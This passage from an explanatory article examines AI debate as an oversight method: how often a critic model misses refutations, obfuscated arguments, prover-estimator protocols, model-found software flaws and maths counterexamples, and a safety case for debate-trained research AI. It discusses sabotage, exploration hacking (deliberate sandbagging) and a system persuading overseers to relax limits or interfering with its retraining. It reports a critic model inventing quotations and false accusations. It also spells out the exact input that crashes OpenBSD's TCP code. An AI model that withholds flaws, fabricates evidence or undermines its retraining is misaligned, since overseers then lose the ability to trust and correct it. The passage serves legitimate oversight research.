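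The researchers then also trained the same model to play Bob. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy no longer collapsed. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside Alice gave no improvement, which suggests that Bob has to keep adapting to what she tries.

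In another run, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, probably because that was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test because they did not run it on a model that had learned to deceive.

### Planted bugs and natural bugs

Researchers need to know where the errors are to measure a miss rate, so they often plant them. LAVA, a 2016 system, automatically plants bugs for testing fuzzers. It runs a program on a sample input and looks for input bytes that the program reads but barely uses. It then adds code that corrupts memory if those bytes equal a particular number. REDQUEEN's almost perfect score, described earlier, was on a set of LAVA bugs.

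In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues compared planted bugs with natural ones. They ran eight fuzzers on LAVA's standard test set and on programs from Rode0day, a competition with newer planted bugs, for a total of 83.5 years of processor time. The fuzzers triggered 3,421 planted bugs. The same programs contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

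This comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of the natural bugs are visible only with AddressSanitizer, and the experiment ran without it. The 17 in tcpdump, which analyses network traffic, need command-line options that the experiment never used. Neither problem explains why the fuzzers missed two bugs in file, a program that identifies file types. They reached all but 13 of the 1,831 blocks of code involved in that program's four known bugs, but triggered none of the four bugs. Improved versions of AFL++ and Honggfuzz later found three of the four occasionally.

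The planted bugs were also easier in ways that had little to do with how dangerous they were:

- **Location.** LAVA plants bugs along a path that the program has already taken, so that it can be sure some input triggers them. In the three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of 204 planted bugs were at most one jump from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. The two natural bugs in file lay at least two functions beyond such code.
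- **Trigger.** In one set of experiments, AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs. It found 655 when the researchers gave it a list of constants extracted from the program, because many of LAVA's triggers are constants of this kind.

Bundt and colleagues tried to make some triggers harder by requiring three input values x, y and z to satisfy an equation such as xy − z = C. Several fuzzers set x and y to zero, which left only z to find.

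Natural bugs also go through a kind of selection. OSS-Fuzz had been testing the `file` utility for years, so the easy bugs had probably been found and fixed before the experiment began. Debate training filters lies in a similar way, and Alice then chooses among those that survive.

A test with planted errors can therefore mislead developers even if its score is accurate. Suppose 90% of the errors in a test are altered figures, of which Bob catches 98%, and 10% are missing assumptions, of which he catches 50%. His overall score is 93%. But if Alice relies only on missing assumptions, he catches half of her lies. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of error would expose this weakness.

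### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

When Bob misses a refutation, he may have no idea that the claim is false. He can also lose when he knows it is false but can't find the mistake in Alice's argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They discovered how common it could be by testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. It works like this:

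1. Alice breaks her argument for a false answer into many steps, all of which have to be true.
2. At least one step is false, but Alice doesn't know which.
3. Bob knows that the answer is false, perhaps because he has a good argument for the opposite. He can infer that one of Alice's steps is wrong, but he can't locate it either.
4. Bob challenges a step. It is almost certainly one of the true ones, so Alice defends it successfully.
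5. Bob can tell the judge only that every step has a small chance of being wrong.
6. The judge can't rely on this, because a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint about a long argument that is correct.

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and Bob has time to check 20. He has a 2% chance of finding the false step. If the judge initially thought there was a 50% chance that Alice was wrong, a fruitless search lowers that only to 49.5%.

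Bob honestly estimates that each step is 99.9% likely to be true. If the errors were independent, 1,000 such steps would all be true 37% of the time. But in this argument, one of the steps must be false. That is the most important thing Bob knows, and his separate estimates leave it out.

It may seem odd that Alice can build such an argument without knowing where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic. Suppose she wants to defend the false claim that a company made a profit. She chooses a statement that is about 50% likely to be true, such as "the company's warehouse contains an even number of boxes", and makes two claims:

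- The warehouse contains an even number of boxes.
- If it contains an even number of boxes, the company made a profit.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the number of boxes is odd, the first claim is false, and if it is even, the second is. Alice can split each claim the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

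No judge would accept an argument about boxes, so in a real debate Alice would choose statements that are relevant to the question and sound like something an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano believe they could do this for every physics question they studied, but when a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, they said they had not tested this systematically.

More effort may not help Bob, because finding the flaw can be much harder than knowing it exists. RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number, and a fast test shows that it is not prime. Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep halving the range and find a factor in about a thousand steps, but nobody has factored this number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular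 example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding a factor is far harder than checking his own proof.

Mathematicians are in a similar position with the Mertens conjecture, which they know is false without knowing a specific number for which it fails. They can show that it is false with a proof that anyone can check. But Bob might know that Alice is wrong from experience with many similar problems, and be unable to turn that experience into an argument the judge can follow.

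### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply to this problem is prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first proposed in 2025. Its rules let Bob win without locating the flaw. At the start, Alice gives her answer and Bob estimates the probability that the claim under debate is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
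3. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

In the last round, a human judges whether Bob's estimate was right. In earlier rounds, his estimate for a claim is compared with the one implied by his estimates for its subclaims. Alice gains from these comparisons only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and she gains little if the error is small.

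Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and Alice's conclusion no chance. She will probably choose a true subclaim, for which his estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one percentage point. Alice now has the hard task of finding a large error in Bob's probabilities.

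A dishonest Bob could use the same method against a true answer. If Alice gives a correct argument with 100 necessary steps, he can say that exactly one is false. Each of his estimates is then off by only one percentage point, but his estimate for the conclusion is completely wrong. The protocol therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of every subclaim changes the conclusion with probability at most

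ρε.

ρ is 100 for an argument whose 100 steps must all be true. It is 4 in the earlier example, where two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim and a majority is enough.

Alice loses if she can find only an unstable argument, even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. They think it is reasonable to require stability when every step depends on imprecise human judgement, but mathematical proofs aren't stable, since a single wrong step can ruin a proof. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

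The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error. Another limit is that the theorem's bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Perhaps more importantly for training, the proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no practical way to find it. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant to settle. Lechner and colleagues argue more generally that research on supervising stronger AI systems should centre on learning.

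Prover-estimator debate has two more weaknesses. Its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues, who include four of the paper's six authors, later addressed both with a new protocol. It makes Alice lose if her argument is too delicate. Otherwise Bob draws one of her subclaims at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are false, and the guarantee holds for every question.

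If Alice's answer is false and the debate has d levels, Bob catches her with probability at least

1/ρᵈ.

For ρ = 4 and five levels, the chance is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would instead take about 9.5 billion judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only access to human judgement is through queries. Stable arguments offer a way around obfuscation, but delicate ones remain a problem. For five levels of arguments in which all 100 steps are necessary, ρᵈ is 10 billion.

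### What favours the honest side

Bob needs to expose only one flaw, which helps him most when Alice has to tell several lies. Suppose every false answer takes two separate lies to defend, and Bob has an independent 99% chance of refuting each. He then misses both once in 10,000 times. If Alice can choose among 500 such pairs, the chance that at least one works is about 5%. If she needed only one lie and had 500 to choose from, it would be 99%. An obfuscated argument weakens Bob's advantage because it may contain only one error.

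Bob can also force Alice to say more by questioning her. Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of Alice whenever she makes a statement, so that Bob can question it later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debaters went on to dispute. If Alice used an ambiguous word and planned to choose its meaning later, her copy may contradict her. People can't be copied, so in the experiments with people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. However, questioning doesn't reveal the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because Alice doesn't know where it is.

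Narrowing the dispute saves the judge a lot of work, because ten rounds of halving reduce an argument of 1,000 steps to about one. But, as in the example about counting primes, Bob has to choose the correct half each time. If he has a 99% chance of choosing correctly in each round, he reaches the false step in 90% of debates. If he has a 90% chance, he reaches it in only 35%.

An honest debater may also argue better, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that language models are more persuasive when they defend what they believe. Whether the truth then wins depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had people judge debates on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. The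 debates raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one answer did not improve it.

The people judging these debates still chose the false statement 42% of the time. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, although that drop may be due to chance.

The debater looking for flaws is sometimes the dishonest one. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, Bob, the critic, learned to invent quotations and accuse Alice of errors she had not made. Giving her a chance to reply made the verdicts more reliable. With the standard judge and no limit on the length of his criticism, Bob won almost every debate by writing more. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave an honest Bob less room to explain a subtle error.

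Debate may still favour the honest side more than other contests do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with the party game Mafia, a task about backdoors in code, and war games. For the same gap in skill between the overseer and the system, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four it succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

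## How well language models find refutations known to exist

Alice and Bob would be language models, so Bob's miss rate depends on how often such models find a refutation that exists. To measure this, researchers need false claims that somebody has already refuted. Otherwise, when a model finds nothing, they can't tell whether there was anything to find. They also need a reliable way to check the refutations a model proposes, and both are easy to get with computer programs.

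### Breaking incorrect programs

In programming contests, entrants write programs that must give the right answer on every permitted input. Suppose the task is to pay an amount with as few coins as possible. A program that always picks the largest coin that fits works for coins of 1, 5 and 10. But with coins of 1, 3 and 4, it pays 6 as 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 uses one coin fewer. That input refutes the claim that the program is correct, and anyone can confirm this by comparing the program's output with a correct program's.

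*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark built from 324 incorrect programs that people submitted to the contest site Codeforces. The model receives the problem and an incorrect program, and writes code that prints an input. It succeeds if the input obeys the problem's rules and makes the program give a wrong answer.

The researchers wanted errors that were hard to expose, so they favoured programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before a human expert broke them. They removed 58 programs that random inputs could break within a minute, and 21 whose writers had deliberately added an error that only one unlikely constant triggers. Those 21 were probably bait, since contestants earn points for breaking each other's programs.

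The best of the five models, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for about 9% of the incorrect programs when given only the problem and the code. The researchers estimated from its contest rating that it could solve nearly half of the same problems from scratch. Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose programs whose counterexamples were hard to find. The table gives results for three of the models.

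| Model | Problems it could solve (estimated) | Programs broken | Programs broken when also shown a correct program | Programs broken by random search with a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 9.9% |
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% | Not reported |

Seeing a correct program hardly helped, so in a debate Bob may know the right answer and still be unable to show where Alice's answer fails.

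Random search helped more. In this method, the model wrote a generator for promising inputs, and the computer ran both programs on those inputs until the outputs differed. The model only had to guess what kind of input might expose a bug, as a programmer does in property-based testing. DeepSeek-V3, the weakest solver in the table, found counterexamples for the most programs this way.

For random search, the model had no correct program to compare against, so it had to write one, which could be slow but had to be correct. On average, 35% of these searches ended with an invalid counterexample, and in 86% of those cases the model's comparison program was wrong. Still, random search let o3-mini break 6% of the programs, none of which it had broken with its other methods.

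The success rate was not clearly related to the difficulty of the problem or the skill of the program's author. It was only about 4% on the programs that had passed all the organisers' tests, although human experts had found a counterexample to each.

These models are now nearly two years old. On PBT-Bench, the 2026 test of planted bugs described earlier, agents using Claude Opus 5 found 85% to 88% of the bugs. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because PBT-Bench gives the agent documentation that indicates which inputs matter, while REFUTE gives no hint about a program's error.

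### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in code added in 1998 to OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini and colleagues explain that the flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers connections over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic.

TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. The sender keeps a list of holes, which are ranges that it has sent but the receiver has not acknowledged. If the sender has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, 11 to 14. When a report of another range arrives, OpenBSD does the following:

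1. It checks that the end of the range lies within the data it is currently sending. It does not check the start.
2. It goes through the list and deletes every hole that the range covers completely.
3. If the range starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far, there must be a new gap. OpenBSD then attaches a new hole to the last one in the list.

The missing check in step 1 is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. Step 3 crashes the machine if step 2 has just deleted the only hole, because the new hole then has nothing to attach to. But both steps can happen only if the range starts at or before byte 11 and also after byte 20, which seems impossible.

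The way OpenBSD compares the numbers makes it possible. TCP's byte numbers have 32 bits and start again from 0 after about 4.3 billion. To allow for this, OpenBSD tests whether a comes before b by calculating a − b and checking whether the result is negative. It stores the result as a signed 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Anything larger wraps round and becomes negative. The test works as long as the two positions are less than 2³¹ apart, as they always are in real traffic. An attacker can instead send a range that starts at 2,147,483,666:

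- 2,147,483,666 − 11 = 2,147,483,655, which is too large and wraps round to −2,147,483,641. By OpenBSD's test, the range starts before byte 11.
- 20 − 2,147,483,666 = −2,147,483,646, which is also negative. By the same test, byte 20 comes before the start of the range.

OpenBSD therefore deletes the only hole, tries to attach a new one and crashes. Ordinary traffic runs both pieces of code all the time, but never for the same range, so a test suite could cover every line and edge of this code without triggering the crash.

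To find such flaws, the researchers gave copies of the model the source code and asked for a security vulnerability. They assigned the copies different files to keep them from all reporting the same bugs, and started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain one. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed.

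Runs average $20 each, so $50 pays for two or three. If each run had a one in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, three runs would have a 0.3% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs, or $60,000. The chance was probably much higher for a run that started on the right file, but a debater who doesn't know where the flaw is also has to pay for searching the wrong files.

The model could test its ideas by running OpenBSD, so a wrong guess did little harm. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer makes them easy to verify. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 112 such bugs in Firefox, and all of them were real. In a debate about a question with no such test, Bob would have to discard his bad objections by judgement alone.

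### Whether newer models find more flaws

Human reviewers had missed the OpenBSD flaw for 27 years, but one flaw can't show how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, separates finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it. It concludes that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

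Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for organisations to search their software with the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

A comparison by Carlini and colleagues partly controls for this. They ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes, while Mythos Preview caused about 600. The cost per run may have differed between models. The result also depends on how well a model turns a flaw into a crash, and nobody knows how many of the entry points contain a flaw, so the figures don't give a miss rate.

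The gain was much smaller on curl, which people and several AI tools had already examined closely. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and reported four others that weren't real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this to mean that those tools had already found what Mythos Preview would have found.

This result doesn't show that few flaws remain in curl, because the tools may all miss the same kinds of flaws. Some of the vulnerabilities that every model in HoF-Bench missed were in curl.

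### Counterexamples to mathematical conjectures

Mathematicians also have an exact check for refutations they can write in a language such as Lean. In 2026, AI systems solved many problems that people had failed to solve, some by disproving a conjecture. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) mentions two examples. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found using Claude Fable 5.

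According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), AI's results in mathematics are generally either counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove or new applications of known techniques. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples (21%) in OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems.

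The AI behind that release therefore didn't succeed mainly by finding counterexamples. This doesn't show that it is worse at refuting than at proving, because the share of its successes that are counterexamples also depends on how many of the open conjectures are false.

The successes don't establish a miss rate either. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, and nobody knows how many of the other 3,600 or so had a counterexample that the model missed. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each unsuccessful attempt cost as much, the search cost $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

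Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures. They selected 68 open problems in advance and gave each of five models $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Bloom had chosen the problems partly for their difficulty, so a typical open problem may be easier. As with OpenAI's 4,000 problems, when a model fails to refute a conjecture, it may have missed a counterexample, or the conjecture may be true.

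Counterexamples also differ in how much work they take to check. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a map turns three numbers into three others using only addition and multiplication, and its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another map of this kind can undo it. To check a proposed counterexample, a computer can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which proves that nothing can undo the map.

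The unit distance conjecture is about how fast the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart can grow as you add points to a plane. No single arrangement can refute a claim about growth, so the refutation needs a rule for building ever larger arrangements and a proof that the rule works.

### The invariant subspace problem

The counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem in December 2026 also needs a proof. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while keeping straight lines straight and the origin fixed. A subspace is a smaller space inside the whole, such as a line or plane through the origin, and it is invariant if the operator never moves its points outside it. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator has an invariant line.

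Mathematicians asked whether something similar holds in a separable Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles still make sense. The question is whether every bounded operator on such a space has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin alone and the whole space. A bounded operator stretches lengths by at most a fixed factor, and a closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points.

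There was evidence for both answers to the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on a Spanish mathematics blog, recounts that mathematicians proved in 1954 and 1973 that large classes of operators have nontrivial invariant subspaces. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without one, but only in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. In January 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes, but someone found a gap within days and they withdrew it. Enflo claimed the same answer in a 2023 preprint.

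On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. In November, a debater arguing for "yes" could have cited seventy years of partial results and a preprint by a leading expert, while the opponent had no published counterexample.

Searching finite-dimensional spaces could not have refuted the claim, because every operator on such a space of two or more dimensions has an invariant line. Claude took operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, extended each one to the infinite-dimensional space, and obtained the counterexample as their limit.

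Nobody can check this operator by trying every subspace, because there are infinitely many. Claude's proof assumes that an invariant subspace exists and derives a contradiction. In the notation used earlier for debate, the refutation has the form "there exists an operator such that, for all subspaces, ...", which has one more quantifier than a refutation by a crashing input.

Claude also built on a partial result. In October, OpenAI had published a construction of an operator without hyperinvariant subspaces, which are subspaces invariant under every operator that commutes with the original one. Such an operator can still have ordinary invariant subspaces, so the construction did not settle the problem. Claude read it on 5 November while working on the proof, and had a full counterexample by 14 November.

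Lean accepted the proof. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper's. Anthropic's files list some differences, including a weaker notion of limit in the Lean version.

For *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate proof checkers. It also expanded every definition in the Lean statement to confirm that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces, where counterexamples were already known. The theorem contradicts Enflo's preprint and another from 2023.

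The auditors then removed the word "closed" from the statement, which made the theorem false. For any point other than the origin, the finite linear combinations of that point and its images under repeated application of the operator form an invariant subspace that is smaller than the whole space but may not be closed. Lean correctly rejected the original proof for the altered statement.

A debate judge could use a similar test. If Bob's objection would count equally against a claim that everyone knows to be true, it can't be a refutation. The complaint that a long argument probably contains a mistake somewhere fails this test.

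### Objections that a person has to judge

Developers want to use debate on questions where neither a program nor a proof checker can decide whether an objection is right. Even the search for software flaws raises some questions of this kind, such as how serious a flaw is. Human contractors checked the severity ratings in 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. They agreed exactly with 89% of the ratings, and 98% were within one level of theirs. This is good evidence that the model can judge the severity of flaws it has found, but it doesn't show how many flaws it missed.

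In debate experiments, researchers often measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict. That figure combines Bob's search with the judge's ability to recognise what he found. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues described earlier, debates raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Suppose the judges were right 90% of the time when a debater raised a decisive point, and 41.3% of the time otherwise. The honest debater would then have raised such a point in about a third of the debates:

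0.335 × 90% + 0.665 × 41.3% ≈ 57.6%.

But the honest debater might also have raised a decisive point in every debate, and the judges might have recognised it in only some of them. In that case, a better search would change nothing, and developers should help the judge. If the debater sometimes failed to find a decisive point, they should work on its search.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need arguments with known flaws and a record of whether Bob mentioned the flaw in each one. They would also have to decide what counts as mentioning it. In the hospital example, Bob might say only that "the two hospitals may not be comparable". This hints at the flaw, but Alice can answer it by showing that the patients' ages match. If researchers count it as a success, they will overestimate how often Bob can refute her. They could instead record separately whether he mentioned the severity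 of the cases and whether he used the survival figures to show that South does better in both groups.

REFUTE avoids this difficulty by running the program. Sinha and colleagues note that many scientific claims are hard to formalise in this way, and suggest testing whether models can find counterexamples to claims written in ordinary language. For debate, the test would also need claims that are false only because of an unstated assumption, since a dishonest Alice can choose to rely on such claims.

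## What a safety argument for debate needs from the search

To judge whether a system trained by debate is safe to use, developers need to know Bob's miss rate, how much damage each miss allows, and whether the rate will stay the same. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for a system trained by debate.

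The sketch describes a hypothetical system that does AI research inside an AI company. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, runs for about 12 hours, and sends back a research paper that would take a person one to two weeks. The developers then reset the data centre. The danger the sketch analyses in detail is sabotage, such as faked data or false conclusions.

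### The four claims

The developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught both debaters to play the game well.
2. When both play well, the system's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause a disaster in this setting.

The search for refutations matters most for claim 1. Buhl and colleagues consider debaters to be playing well when neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy. When rewards stop rising, developers know only that small changes no longer help. Bob may still be missing a whole class of refutations that no small change leads to. Claim 1 therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters aren't missing out on substantial reward from strategies they haven't tried.

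Lechner and colleagues prove an inequality that shows what such a guarantee would provide. If the judge makes no mistakes, then over any series of debates

wrong answers ≤ debates Alice loses + debates Bob loses but could have won.

Developers can count the debates Alice loses, but the judge has already rejected her answers in those. Every wrong answer that gets through comes from a debate Bob lost but could have won, and nobody can count those debates without knowing which refutations he missed.

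Alice's record can look excellent even when Bob is useless. In one of the paper's examples, she picks one of two answers and one of two arguments, keeping any combination that wins and dropping any that loses. The strong argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever Bob replies, but with the weak one, Bob's reply decides the verdict. Suppose Bob always gives the reply that supports her. If she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, a one in four chance, she wins every debate and is wrong every time. On average, she therefore loses at most 1.5 debates in total but is wrong in at least a quarter of them. If Bob always gives the opposite reply, she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

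### Failing to search and holding back

Suppose Bob never asks how ill the patients at the two hospitals were. He may be unable to think of the question, or he may be avoiding it. The transcripts and rewards could be identical in both cases. Researchers call deliberate avoidance exploration hacking. A fuzzer has no motive to hold back, so testers have never needed to rule this out. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiments on it. Models built to hold back could resist later training, but monitors could detect them.

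Buhl and colleagues try to avoid the question of motive. In a reply to readers, they argue that a debater that deliberately leaves a flaw unmentioned could have earned more reward by mentioning it. Showing that little extra reward is available would therefore be evidence against both deliberate withholding and an ordinary failure to search. They don't yet know how to show this reliably, but list several ideas. Developers could sample many attempts from a model they trust and use the best as a minimum that Bob should match. They could also freeze Alice and train Bob further. If her win rate then fell from 90% to 70%, Bob had been forgoing wins in a fifth of the debates. If it stayed at 90%, there may be no more wins to find, or the extra training may have missed them too.

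Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests training critics intensively on flaws that people inserted or already knew about. It also suggests using several different models and training all of them on the best attempt that any of them makes, so that an objection one model avoids can still enter training if another model raises it.

One reader of the safety case objected that a guarantee covering every case would be almost as hard to get as an aligned AI. For example, the model might know a password of 12 random letters that the judge could check. There are about 10¹⁷ possibilities and a wrong guess earns nothing, so no realistic amount of exploration would show that the model was forgoing a reward. The same reader thought handling particular cases, up to some level of capability, was very doable.

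The reader also expected that more training would always make the debaters somewhat better, so developers wouldn't know when to stop. Even if the improvement levelled off, they couldn't conclude that the debaters had been trained enough. In the maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy under debate training levelled off below the accuracy reached by training on the correct answers, and the researchers don't know why. They could see this gap only because they had the correct answers.

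### Why the case needs low stakes

Suppose the system makes a million decisions, Alice tries to convince Bob of something false in every one, and he fails to catch 1 in 1,000. About 1,000 errors get through. If each costs $100 to fix, the total is $100,000, or ten cents per decision, and the system may be well worth using.

If a single error is enough for disaster, the chance of avoiding one is

0.999¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰,

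which is less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴. Alice may of course be honest most of the time. But if she lies in only one decision in 1,000, the chance of disaster is still about 63%. To bring it below 1% when she lies every time, Bob's miss rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, developers would need about 300 million test debates without a miss to show that.

Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their case to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage. Since they can't tell which errors will remain, they treat each one as if a skilled saboteur had chosen it. They argue that sabotaging a paper would take several bad actions within one run.

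The number of errors needed for sabotage makes a large difference. Suppose the million decisions consist of 1,000 runs of 1,000 decisions each, with an average of one error per run. If sabotage takes three errors and the errors are independent, about 80 runs will contain enough. If it takes ten, the chance that even one run contains enough is about 1 in 9,000. But if Alice finds a blind spot and uses it ten times in a row, the same 1,000 errors could sabotage 100 runs. The resets make it harder for her to spread sabotage over several runs, although Buhl and colleagues note that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

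Claim 3 relies on continued training. The questions may change once the system is in use, or the system may have behaved well only during training. Debaters therefore argue over every answer and action, and developers keep retraining the system on the verdicts. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the extra damage would then grow no faster than a constant times

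ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the share of answers that are wrong even when both debaters play well.

The first term covers mistakes that the system makes before the next update corrects them. Increasing the number of decisions from 10,000 to a million multiplies this term by only 10. The second term grows by a factor of 100, because retraining doesn't remove lies that Bob never refutes. With ρ = $100 and ε′ = 1/1,000, the second term is the same $100,000 as before.

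Continued training can't help if the first serious error is a disaster. For such settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many possible actions before the system carries one out, but they are far from confident that this would work. They also agreed with a critic that claim 4 is the weakest part of the sketch, partly because the system might persuade people to relax the restrictions or interfere with its own retraining.

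### Matching the evidence to the claims

The tools from testing and logic could support different parts of this argument.

| Evidence | Claim it could support | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that an honest Bob catches lies | 2, and the part of 1 that says a good strategy exists | The trained Bob follows that strategy, and the judge answers the final question correctly |
| Coverage figure | 1, mainly by exposing gaps | The gaps it shows are places where refutations could be |
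| Residual-risk bound | 1 | Bob is frozen, his attempts are independent, and he is trying |
| Test with known flaws | 1, and the error rate used in 4 | The test flaws are as hard to find as those Alice would choose |
| Independent searcher | 1, and 3 if it keeps checking during use | It doesn't miss the same flaws as Bob |

The protocol by Li and colleagues comes closest to a completeness proof for debate. In the earlier example with five levels, reducing the miss rate to 1 in 1,000 would take about 7,070 debates on each claim. Bob has to draw subclaims with the prescribed probabilities. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, ordinary software could make the draw instead, so developers wouldn't have to trust him to do it.

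The assumption about the judge is harder to remove. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to even out during training and worry mainly about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues give a reason to worry about any wrong verdict. They study debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge, and let d be the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge. In their worst cases, k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to kd, so a single wrong verdict can cause more mistakes in a subject that is harder to learn.

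Debaters may also raise questions that the judges have never considered. One reader worried that people would then give confused answers or need a very long time. Buhl and colleagues replied that they were looking for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions differ too much from the ones that people usually answer correctly.

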